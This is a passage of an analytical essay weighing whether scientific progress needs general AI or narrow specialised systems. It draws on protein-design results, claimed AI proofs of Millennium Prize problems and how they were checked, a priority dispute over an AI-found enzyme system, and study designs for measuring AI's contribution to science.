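Han and colleagues also let eleven of the models use tools. Ten could search the web and run code, and one could only search the web. The best score rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%. But none had specialised scientific software, such as a program for interpreting spectra, so the results don't show how a general agent with narrow tools would perform.

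### Specialisation against scale

Narrow models still lead in structure prediction. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, released one called ESMFold2 in May. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) reports that ESMFold2 has produced binders for five disease targets, which laboratory tests confirmed, and that Biohub's models have generated a database of 1.1 billion predicted structures. That is more than five times AlphaFold's 200 million.

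Before the Claude experiment, Anthropic tested how well specialised models could pick out the 391 binders among 3,532 designs that laboratories had already measured. AlphaFold 3 had an average precision of 0.55, a faster version of ESMFold2 had 0.62, and a combination of three newer models had 0.66. AlphaFold 3's scores came from fewer runs, which may explain part of the gap. The test included no general language model as a predictor, and the prompt in the later experiment told Claude to use specialised predictors.

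Goldfeder and colleagues would expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. They also note that an ordinary chess program can easily beat Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever. Hassabis and Elon Musk object that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

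Neither side of that exchange settles what kind of AI science needs. The theorem covers every possible problem, including ones with no pattern to learn. But scientific problems share physics, chemistry and mathematics, so training in one field may help in another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept something like this when they recommend that AI first acquire generic knowledge and then specialise. Only experiments can show how much training in other fields helps.

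The opposing argument is that general methods overtake hand-built ones. The best-known version is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built in their own knowledge of the problem, then lost to simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power. People who expect language models to absorb every speciality often cite the essay.

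Sutton's claim is about how systems learn, and a system that learns by a general method may still do only one job. The fast version of ESMFold2, for example, works without the set of related protein sequences that the other predictors received in Anthropic's tests, yet it picked out binders at least as well as the full version. Its developers replaced some of the biological input with learning, and the system was still narrow. Sutton's history is therefore compatible with the view that narrow systems are enough for major scientific benefits. A general model that predicted structures as well as ESMFold2, with no specialised tools, would be much better evidence against that view.

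### When a benchmark lead predicts discoveries

A lead on a benchmark is most likely to carry over to the laboratory if the score has already predicted experimental results on similar problems. The specialised binding scores did this for most targets, ranking binders better than chance on 12 of the 13 that Shanehsazzadeh could evaluate. But they were almost no use for predicting the failures. None of Claude's 90 designs bound to a bacterial protein called MBP, although their typical score was 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 for two targets on which Claude did well. The scores were also poor predictors of which binders would be strongest. Boltz-2 had a similar weakness among its 100 most promising compounds, so a model can lead on average and still not help researchers choose among the best candidates.

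SEE is further from discovery because every question has a known answer. A high score would suggest that a model can read experimental evidence reliably, which any AI scientist would have to do, but not that it can find a question worth asking. The average score can also hide large differences between tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the abilities of general AI "jagged", because leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. A laboratory that wants to use a model to count cells should therefore test it on that task.

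Success at one task may not transfer to the next. When Smith and colleagues tried one of GPT-5's best recipes on twelve other proteins, it produced only six in amounts visible on a standard gel. Nobody has confirmed the structures of Claude's binders or tested what they do in a living cell, and the binders would still have to prove stable, safe and effective in patients.

Even if one system reliably outperforms another on a task, that advantage produces discoveries only if the task is limiting research progress. TNFα is one of the hardest targets for protein designers, but doctors already have five approved biological drugs that block it, so another binder would probably do little for patients. The same hit rate could matter far more for a disease with a known target that scientists have never managed to block.

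## Mathematical results from general-purpose models

The strongest evidence for general systems comes from mathematics. Specialised models did most of the designing in Claude's protein experiments, but a proof requires neither protein models nor a laboratory. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute since 2000. More claims followed in October and November.

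### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid that can't be compressed, and in units that make its density and viscosity equal to 1, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + Δu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity, p is the pressure and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The term (u·∇)u describes the flow carrying its own momentum, which can concentrate motion into smaller and faster whirls. The viscosity term, Δu, smooths them out. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a blow-up. Clay accepts four answers: versions A and B, in which smooth flows last forever, and versions C and D, in which they can break down and a smooth outside force is allowed.

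OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the problem. In its argument, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward, stretches and spins ever faster. Lei and Ren rewrote the argument for human readers in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* and *Part II* (both 2026). In their version, whenever the time left before blowup falls by a factor of 100, the radius of the vortex's core falls tenfold and its speed rises slightly more than tenfold. The core's volume falls almost a thousandfold. Energy depends on volume and the square of the speed, so the core's energy falls about tenfold. The speed can therefore grow without limit while the energy stays finite.

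This vortex doesn't quite satisfy the equations, and the outside force needed to make up the difference would be infinite, which the rules don't allow. The proof instead adds rapid oscillations, called pulses, in a ring around the core. The vortex first amplifies each pulse, then viscosity damps it, and the average momentum that the pulses carry cancels the difference. The pulses introduce smaller errors, which further rounds of correction reduce until the remaining force is smooth even at the moment of blow-up.

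On 1 September, OpenAI's staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and noted that mathematicians and AI models had produced it together.

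### What people have checked

GPT-6 Astra, a released OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. That check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). But the check applies only to the code, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the code and the written paper contain different arguments. For example, the paper uses four extra derivatives of one function to bound the derivatives of another, while the Lean version needs five, so the paper claims slightly more than the code establishes.

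Bastounis and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so the successful check was not evidence that the original argument was valid. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code supports the theorem.

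Lei and Ren's account is useful because it gives mathematicians a second written version to examine. Other mathematicians have begun to study the limits of the construction. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol showed in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) that flows of this general type stay smooth if the force is analytic, a stricter condition than smoothness. Zero force is analytic, so a blow-up without outside force would need a different construction.

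Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed a proof on 20 November. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that they had not released a numerical data file that the proof depends on, so nobody else could check it fully. Clay said in September that the original problem had "apparently been settled", but it won't consider a solution for the prize until at least two years after publication. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

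Credit for the result is also disputed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on related equations with the help of Claude and Codex. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts they kept in Codex. OpenAI said that nobody there had seen the work before its release, and later that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Scientific American reports that he also alleged that OpenAI turned to the outside force, a neglected part of the problem, after hearing about the pair's work. OpenAI says it gave all four versions of the problem to its agents. If people supplied the crucial direction, the model deserves less credit for ingenuity, but neither Buckmaster's account nor OpenAI's gives a narrow system any role.

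### The 722 manuscripts and two more prize problems

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published roughly one family for every eleven problems posed.

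The claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding which problems computers can solve approximately, and of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the findings. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

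OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until others can use the model. How the papers were produced matters more for judging how much of the work the model did alone than for judging whether a theorem is true.

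Two more results concern Millennium problems. OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Proving this is half of the prize problem. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He chose the approach, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, he said in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

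| Claim | Formal check | What people had confirmed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with a force | Complete | Lei and Ren had written a readable account; Clay had not finished its review |
| 722 manuscripts | About 42% of main results in October | Most still lacked independent review when OpenAI released them |
| Yang–Mills existence | Complete, about 1 million lines | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI agreed that the code addresses the right problem, but did not claim to understand the full written proof |
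| Riemann hypothesis | Complete, about 17 million lines | Two Lean organisations certified the statement and proof; nobody fully understood the argument |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up without a force | Missing numerical data | Outsiders could not yet check it fully |

### Whether a narrow system could have done it

Google DeepMind built narrow systems for mathematics before these results. AlphaGeometry (2024) combines a program that deduces facts about a diagram with a language model trained only on geometry. When the program can't finish a proof, the model adds a point or line to the diagram. AlphaProof, announced the same year, searches for proofs in Lean and learns from the attempts that pass Lean's checks. Together with an improved AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. General language models reached gold-medal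 standard a year later. AlphaProof also relied partly on general AI, because a version of Gemini had translated its practice problems into Lean. Olympiad problems have known answers, so success on them is much weaker evidence than an answer to an open question.

Specialised neural networks have come closer to the Navier–Stokes problem. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), Yongji Wang and colleagues, including Buckmaster, looked for blow-ups that disappear if the starting conditions change even slightly, which ordinary simulations tend to miss. They used networks to generate a shape for the flow and adjust it to reduce the error in the equations. They found new candidate blow-ups in three simpler fluid models. These are numerical results rather than proofs, but some are accurate enough to be a starting point for a computer-assisted proof.

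One of the three models describes flow through a porous material. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, in *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), later proved a blow-up for the same equation with an outside force. They used Claude to reproduce an earlier human proof, and Claude and Codex to write much of the text and keep track of constants. The ideas for extending the proof were largely their own. The specialised networks had studied a version without the force, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they do show what each kind of system contributed.

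Someone has to choose the type of blow-up that such networks look for. A natural choice is a flow that keeps exactly the same shape as it shrinks, but Lei and Ren point out that earlier theorems rule out large classes of these flows when there is no outside force. OpenAI's solution needed a vortex that only nearly works, together with pulses to correct it. A specialised network might have calculated the vortex once somebody had thought of this combination, but we have no evidence that one could have come up with the combination itself.

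Researchers could use the Lean files to test narrow provers. They could remove the proofs, give the bare statements to a system like AlphaProof, and allow it as much computing power as OpenAI's model used. They would need to keep the published solutions out of its training data. If the narrow prover proved most of the statements, OpenAI's results would be weak evidence that general AI is needed, but they would be much stronger evidence if it proved only a few.

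Another useful experiment would be to train a language model on mathematics and code alone, which would make it narrow under the working rule. If it matched OpenAI's model, knowledge of other subjects, such as biology and history, would have been unnecessary. OpenAI's model may already be more specialised than it appears. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports speculation that the October papers were a by-product of training that rewarded correct proofs. Outsiders can't test the model's other abilities until OpenAI releases it.

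These experiments would not show how long people would have taken without general AI. The physicist Edward Witten says the Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, he suggests that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. If so, the obstacle was a shortage of skilled labour more than a missing idea, and a few more determined specialists might have done the work that general AI did.

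On present evidence, I would be tempted by neither extreme reading of these results, and forecasters should be wary of both.

 

The record still favours the view that general AI is needed for the items on the knowledge list. DeepMind had narrow provers two years earlier and had applied specialised networks to blow-ups specifically, yet general models produced the proofs. This evidence is weaker than it looks because spending was unequal, and a fair comparison would require giving a narrow prover a budget of millions of dollars.

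### From proofs to experiments

Extending this success to the rest of science depends on three conditions that mathematics meets unusually well:

1. A computer can check a proposed answer at very little cost.
2. The result comes back quickly enough for the system to learn from it and try again.
3. Nobody has to measure anything new.

Even in mathematics, the first condition covers only part of the work, because people still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the intended problem and that the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the keeper of a list of Erdős problems had missed, as The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

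Biology usually meets none of these three conditions. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast checking mathematical candidates, which takes negligible resources, with biomedical tests, which are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Lean identifies the step at which a proof fails, but a drug's failure in phase 2 could be due to the target, the dose or the choice of patients. Some laboratory work is much faster than clinical trials. Ginkgo's robots tested an average of about 200 of GPT-5's mixtures a day, while the melanoma vaccine trial needed two years of follow-up to answer one main question.

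Chemistry lies in between. Robots can run many reactions quickly, and physics calculations can screen molecules before anyone makes them. But the calculations are approximate, so a chemist still has to test whether the molecule works.

In physics, a computer can check whether a derivation follows from a theory's assumptions, but not whether nature obeys the theory. Witten calls the Yang–Mills proof very important but expects it to change little about how physicists work, because the theory's predictions already match experiments. In a News India Times column, Gautam Mukunda cites Amodei's own remark that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Mukunda also notes that Los Alamos, where the theorists worked, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost. Most of the money went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

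Defenders of general AI can reply that mathematical ability may transfer to sciences that rely heavily on theory. If the data already exist and the missing step is a long derivation, a model that is better at mathematics could make progress without a new experiment. There is some early evidence that skills transfer between fields. Hindustan Times describes preliminary research led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which training a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on protein-folding questions also improved its spatial, scientific and general reasoning. But the experiment did not test whether training in mathematics improves predictions about the physical world.

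Researchers could test whether mathematical training improves a model's scientific predictions by comparing two versions of the same model, one saved before that training and one after. Both would predict the results of experiments that laboratories had completed but not published. A third version would receive the same amount of training on another subject, to separate the effect of mathematics from that of extra training in general. An advantage for the mathematical version would support the idea that mathematical training transfers to science, particularly if the advantage appeared in physics and chemistry problems that require little calculation.

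The Navier–Stokes result also shows why a famous theorem may have little practical effect. Engineers have solved the equations numerically for decades, and Cook says in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that the theoretical properties at issue are of little practical interest.

### An experimental result of equal weight

Finding a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure would be a comparable achievement. Physicists have sought such a superconductor for decades, and other laboratories could check the discovery by making and testing a sample. In 2023, researchers in South Korea claimed that a material called LK-99 was one, but attempts to reproduce the result cast serious doubt on the claim within weeks.

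A materials discovery would support the view that general AI is needed only if a general agent proposed the material and how to make it, and several independent laboratories confirmed the result. Human teams using specialised materials models would also need to search for it with the same data, computing budget and number of laboratory tests. If they failed repeatedly while the agent succeeded, quick verification could not explain the agent's advantage, because both sides would face the same slow experiments. Anthropic's September 2026 claim that Claude discovered a possible successor to CRISPR is closer to this standard than any theorem, but its weight depends on how much Claude contributed.

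## Studies of how much AI contributed to a result

To judge how much an AI system contributed to a discovery, we have to ask whether and when someone would have made it without the system. If Claude finds an enzyme in September 2026 and a doctoral student would have reported it in March 2027, the discovery came six months earlier because of Claude, even if Claude did all the work.

How much an AI system contributed to a result depends on what would have taken its place. Without Claude, Anthropic's biologists might have needed months, or only a week with a program written for the job. Another laboratory might also have published first. Comparing Claude with unaided biologists makes its contribution look largest, but this comparison is the least useful for judging whether science needs general AI, because it leaves out both narrow tools and other researchers.

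Counting the discoveries credited to AI doesn't measure its effect on a whole field. Suppose ten laboratories use AI, and each publishes a result one month before a rival would have. Each can truthfully say that AI made its discovery, but the field gets each result only a month earlier. A tool could also save 10,000 scientists two weeks a year each, or nearly 400 years of work annually, without producing one famous result.

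### The enzyme system that two groups claim

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports the first result from a laboratory the company set up that spring to test whether general models could make such discoveries systematically. The system, which Anthropic named ART, is found in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It has a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighboring partner gene, and a row of evenly spaced repeats that resembles part of CRISPR. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic's claim that Claude discovered something new therefore depends on the repeats and the partner protein.

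*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team asked Claude to search 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for undescribed reverse transcriptase systems. Agents running the model Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours across 949 sessions without human intervention. One agent carried out each task and another reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. ART came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA next to an odd enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats and searched the literature.

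Nobody knows what ART does. In published data from a phage that attacks *Staphylococcus*, short RNAs copied from the repeats made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection, so the repeats probably have some use. But Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active, let alone that it edits genes. Even if Claude deserves all the credit, ART would not yet add to a count of healthy life-years or approved therapies.

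Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had made the discovery first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) carried the New York Times report of his claim, and The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* summarises his timeline.

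| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Mestre first finds the enzymes, by his account |
| From about 2023 | He works regularly with Claude and uploads drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts |
| By September 2025 | His group has identified the associated RNA molecules, by his account |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic forms its biology group |
| 23 September 2026 | Anthropic announces ART |
| Late September 2026 | Mestre makes his claim public |
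| 11 October 2026 | Anthropic's manuscript appears on a public preprint server, without peer review |

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre told CNN the two results are "essentially the same finding". His group also analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found unaided. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to them.

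The reply about publications doesn't answer Mestre's point, since his work was unpublished. But his accusation is narrower than some headlines suggest. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately, and that he admits he cannot prove the company used it at all. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin made a similar point, calling such systems "really good at grunt work" under expert direction and noting that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

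Coincidence is also a reasonable explanation for the overlap. Both groups were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases in public data, and few datasets record what a phage's RNA does during infection. Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. When several groups are close to the same discovery, overlap between two of them is weak evidence that one copied the other.

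Whether general AI was needed depends less on who is right about copying than on whether Mestre already had the repeats and the partner protein. If he did, biologists would have learned of them when he published, perhaps within a year or two. The stronger his claim to priority, the less Claude accelerated the field, even if none of the text of his drafts reached the model. Mestre used Claude for much of his own work, so it is not a clean example of science without general AI, but he dates the first step to 2022, before Anthropic had released Claude to the public.

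### Records that would decide the dispute

A neutral reviewer could settle most of this without either side having to publish its files. The reviewer would need four sets of records:

- **The prompts**, including drafts and any earlier searches that Anthropic ran and did not report. A request for new reverse transcriptases and nothing else would support Anthropic. Hints about phages or repeats would support Mestre.
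- **The logs of all 949 sessions.** These would show what the agent had read before it noticed the repeats, and whether anyone stepped in.
- **Mestre's files**, with dates that somebody else can verify. They would have to describe the repeats and the partner protein, because the enzyme alone was already public.
- **The training records for Mythos 5.** The reviewer could search them for distinctive passages from his drafts, and check whether the settings on his account allowed Anthropic to train on his chats.

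An independent rerun on a model whose training data exclude Mestre's findings would be better still. But he has been using Claude for about three years, so a version old enough to exclude them would be far too weak for a fair test. Outsiders could instead run the original prompt ten times on Mythos 5 and count how often it reports ART, and how often it reports comparable systems that other laboratories have found but never published or discussed with Claude. A leak would look likely if ART turned up in nine runs and the other systems almost never did. If they all turned up about equally often, Claude could have found ART without a leak.

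The rerun should include a narrow program for comparison. Programs that detect repeated stretches of DNA have existed since the 1990s, and someone could run one on the DNA beside all 200,000 enzyme clusters and rank the results. If ART ranked near the top, a biologist could have found it quickly with an old program. A defender of general AI could answer that nobody had told the agents to look for repeats, and that the idea was the contribution. That reply is fair but limited, because scientists first noticed CRISPR itself as an odd run of repeats, which gave biologists a good reason to look for others.

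A second dispute began in November, when Anthropic reported that Claude had helped to show that bacteria and viruses can make vaults. These are hollow protein shells whose function is unknown, and human cells contain thousands of them. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Mestre had been using Claude to develop a program that models how similar proteins assemble into bacterial and viral vaults, and that he found the overlap suspicious. Anthropic again denied any influence. Two overlaps with the same researcher are more suspicious than one, but we would also expect them if he and Anthropic's biologists had similar interests. Other scientists had also already found related gene sequences in bacteria.

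The work in the vault project can be roughly divided between Claude and the scientists. Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins and helped choose 44 genes. Fifteen of these yielded protein that the scientists could purify, and seven formed vault-like particles. Anthropic says that Claude helped cut purification from three days to 90 minutes and built a structural model in 34 hours instead of several weeks. Claude also suggested some useless experiments. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently begun advising the project, said it was hard to tell how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). The obvious comparison would be a university laboratory with the same money but no Claude. Anthropic reports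 savings of weeks. Losing that time would be a small delay under any threshold proposed so far, unless a project needed hundreds of such steps in sequence.

### How to measure an effect on a field

For a whole field, researchers can compare many scientists who use a tool with many who don't. The usual method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in output among the adopters and subtracts the change among everyone else, on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. These invented figures show the average number of protein structures that a laboratory solves each year:

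| Laboratories | Before the tool | After the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| All non-adopters | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Non-adopters that resembled the adopters beforehand | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Suppose output rises from four to seven structures a year in laboratories that adopt an AI tool, and from two to three in those that don't. Comparing the two groups afterwards would attribute four structures a year to the tool (7 − 3). Difference-in-differences compares their growth instead, which lowers the estimate to two (3 − 1) because the adopters were already ahead. But strong laboratories often adopt new tools first, and they may also be growing faster. Matching partly corrects for this by pairing each adopter with a non-adopter that had the same output and growth beforehand. If output in the matched non-adopters rises by two structures a year, the estimate falls to one (3 − 2).

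Matching works only for recorded differences. If a laboratory hires a brilliant scientist who introduces the tool and also works twice as hard as her predecessor, the estimate of the tool's effect will include the effect of her talent and effort.

Competition can also inflate the estimate. Suppose there are equal numbers of adopters and non-adopters. Each adopter solves one more structure a year than before, and each non-adopter solves one fewer because an adopter got there first. Difference-in-differences gives a gain of two structures a year per adopter, although the field as a whole solves no more than before.

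### What the field studies have found

The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, has estimated AlphaFold's effect on structural biology. DeepMind quoted its main results in a five-year review of AlphaFold in 2025. Researchers who used AlphaFold 2 increased their submissions of new experimental structures by over 40%, and these structures tended to be less like known ones. Papers linked to AlphaFold were also twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles.

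AlphaFold's predicted shapes help experimenters interpret X-ray and microscope data, so they can make measurement easier, even though they might have been expected to make it pointless. The result is good evidence that a narrow system can speed up a field's work. It is much weaker evidence about medicine, because a structure is several steps away from a treatment. The estimated effect could be too high if stronger laboratories adopted AlphaFold first, or too low because the predictions are free to everyone and some of the supposed non-users probably benefited from them.

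Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined a much broader set of tools in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980 relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists studied and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another's work.

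Prolific scientists are more likely to use AI at least once, even if it has no effect on their output, so the first figure doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's productivity. If every paper has a 5% chance of involving AI, someone with 20 papers has a 64% chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 23% for someone with five. Any study that sorts scientists by whether they have ever used AI has to correct for this.

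Hao and colleagues found that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics and moves towards areas that already have plenty of data, as we would expect from Hassabis's three conditions. If so, a count of papers or structures will overstate progress on diseases like Alzheimer's, where the main obstacle is missing measurements. Most of the AI in their sample was narrow because general language models are so recent. Comparing the range of topics before and after 2023 would show whether general systems lead scientists back to a wider range. They might not, since language models also learn most about the subjects with the most text.

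Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for signs that language models had helped write 2.1 million preprints, and followed each author's output after the first sign appeared (*Scientific production in the era of large language models*, *Science*, 2025). Output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background. It rose most for researchers who probably spoke English as a second language, judging by their names and institutions.

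That pattern suggests that the models mostly saved time on writing. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that elaborate prose, which used to indicate a better paper, indicated a worse one when a language model had helped write it. More papers of lower quality would not obviously benefit science. The data end in mid-2024, before agents could run a protein-design campaign, so the study is a poor guide to what general systems can do now.

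### A welcome result that did not hold up

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper that seemed to solve the problem of stronger teams adopting AI first. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large American company that had introduced a materials-design tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company's product innovation rose by 17%. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the weakest third gained little.

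The tool was a specialised model, so the figures strongly supported the narrow-sufficiency view. They also supported some economists' argument that human judgement becomes more valuable when machines generate the ideas. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Acemoglu and Autor disowned it. MIT did not explain what was wrong, citing privacy rules.

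The materials paper should now be given no weight in either direction. It also shows why a result can't be more trustworthy than its data, even if the study's design is perfect. Suppose a sound study would report a large gain with a probability of 0.8 if a tool works and 0.01 if it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 80. If one such study in twenty rests on unreliable data and reports a large gain whether or not the tool works, the ratio falls to about 14. Nobody outside the company could check the materials data, and nobody outside Anthropic can yet check the logs of the enzyme search. Readers who would like general AI to be necessary should be as careful with those logs as the paper's admirers should have been with its data.

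### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares narrow and general systems on the same outcome. The AlphaFold study covers one narrow system, Kusumegi and colleagues cover language models, and Hao and colleagues group many kinds of AI together. A 40% rise in structures can't be meaningfully compared with a 40% rise in preprints.

The protein-design contests come closest to measuring how much AI contributed. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Mythos Preview's hit rate on RBX1 reached 40% when the model worked only on that target. But Claude and the human entrants worked under unequal conditions, and a hit rate in one contest doesn't measure AI's effect on a field.

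A better study would randomise the problems instead of the laboratories. Biologists know of thousands of protein families whose function is unknown. A funder could choose 700 of them, assign half at random to each of two programmes, and give both programmes equally good scientists, the same budget and the newest specialised tools. One programme would also receive each new general model as it came out, while the other would use only the general models available when the study began. The study would record the date when anyone, anywhere, first confirmed each family's function.

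This design measures delay directly. If the programme with new general models explains 40% of its families in five years and the other takes seven years to reach that share, the delay for problems of this kind is two years. The design also avoids the error due to competition, because beating a rival by a month moves the date by only a month. With 350 families in each group, the funder would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 30% after five years.

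Outside scientists could use the newest models on any of the families, which would shrink the gap and make general AI look less important than it is. Choosing obscure families would reduce this bias. Before the work began, the funder would need to publish the list of families and the rules for confirming a function. It would also need to keep dated logs of every AI session.

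## Successes and failures of autonomous AI scientists

An autonomous AI scientist chooses hypotheses, plans and analyses experiments, and reports the results with little human direction. Anthropic's enzyme search worked roughly like this once people had chosen the subject. Developers build most of these systems around general language models, but it is a mistake to count each success as evidence that science needs general AI, or each failure as evidence that it doesn't.

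If an autonomous AI scientist fails at a task, that system was not sufficient for it, but people may still need general AI to do it. If today's agents can't find the cause of Alzheimer's disease, human scientists with narrow tools may not find it either, and a later general system might be the only thing that could. A success shows that a general system was sufficient in one case, but the system was needed only if people with narrow tools would have taken much longer.

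| General agent | Human scientists with narrow tools | What follows for this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 1 year | Succeed in 2 years | Evidence against general necessity |
| Succeeds in 1 year | Have no answer after 15 years | Evidence for general necessity |
| Fails | Succeed in 2 years | Evidence against general necessity |
| Fails | Have no answer after 15 years | Very little, since missing data may have stopped both |

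If the scientists have an answer within two years, general AI wasn't necessary, even if the agent also found one. The middle column therefore matters more than the agent's result, but published studies of AI scientists rarely include the data needed to fill it in.

### Two attempts at machine-learning research

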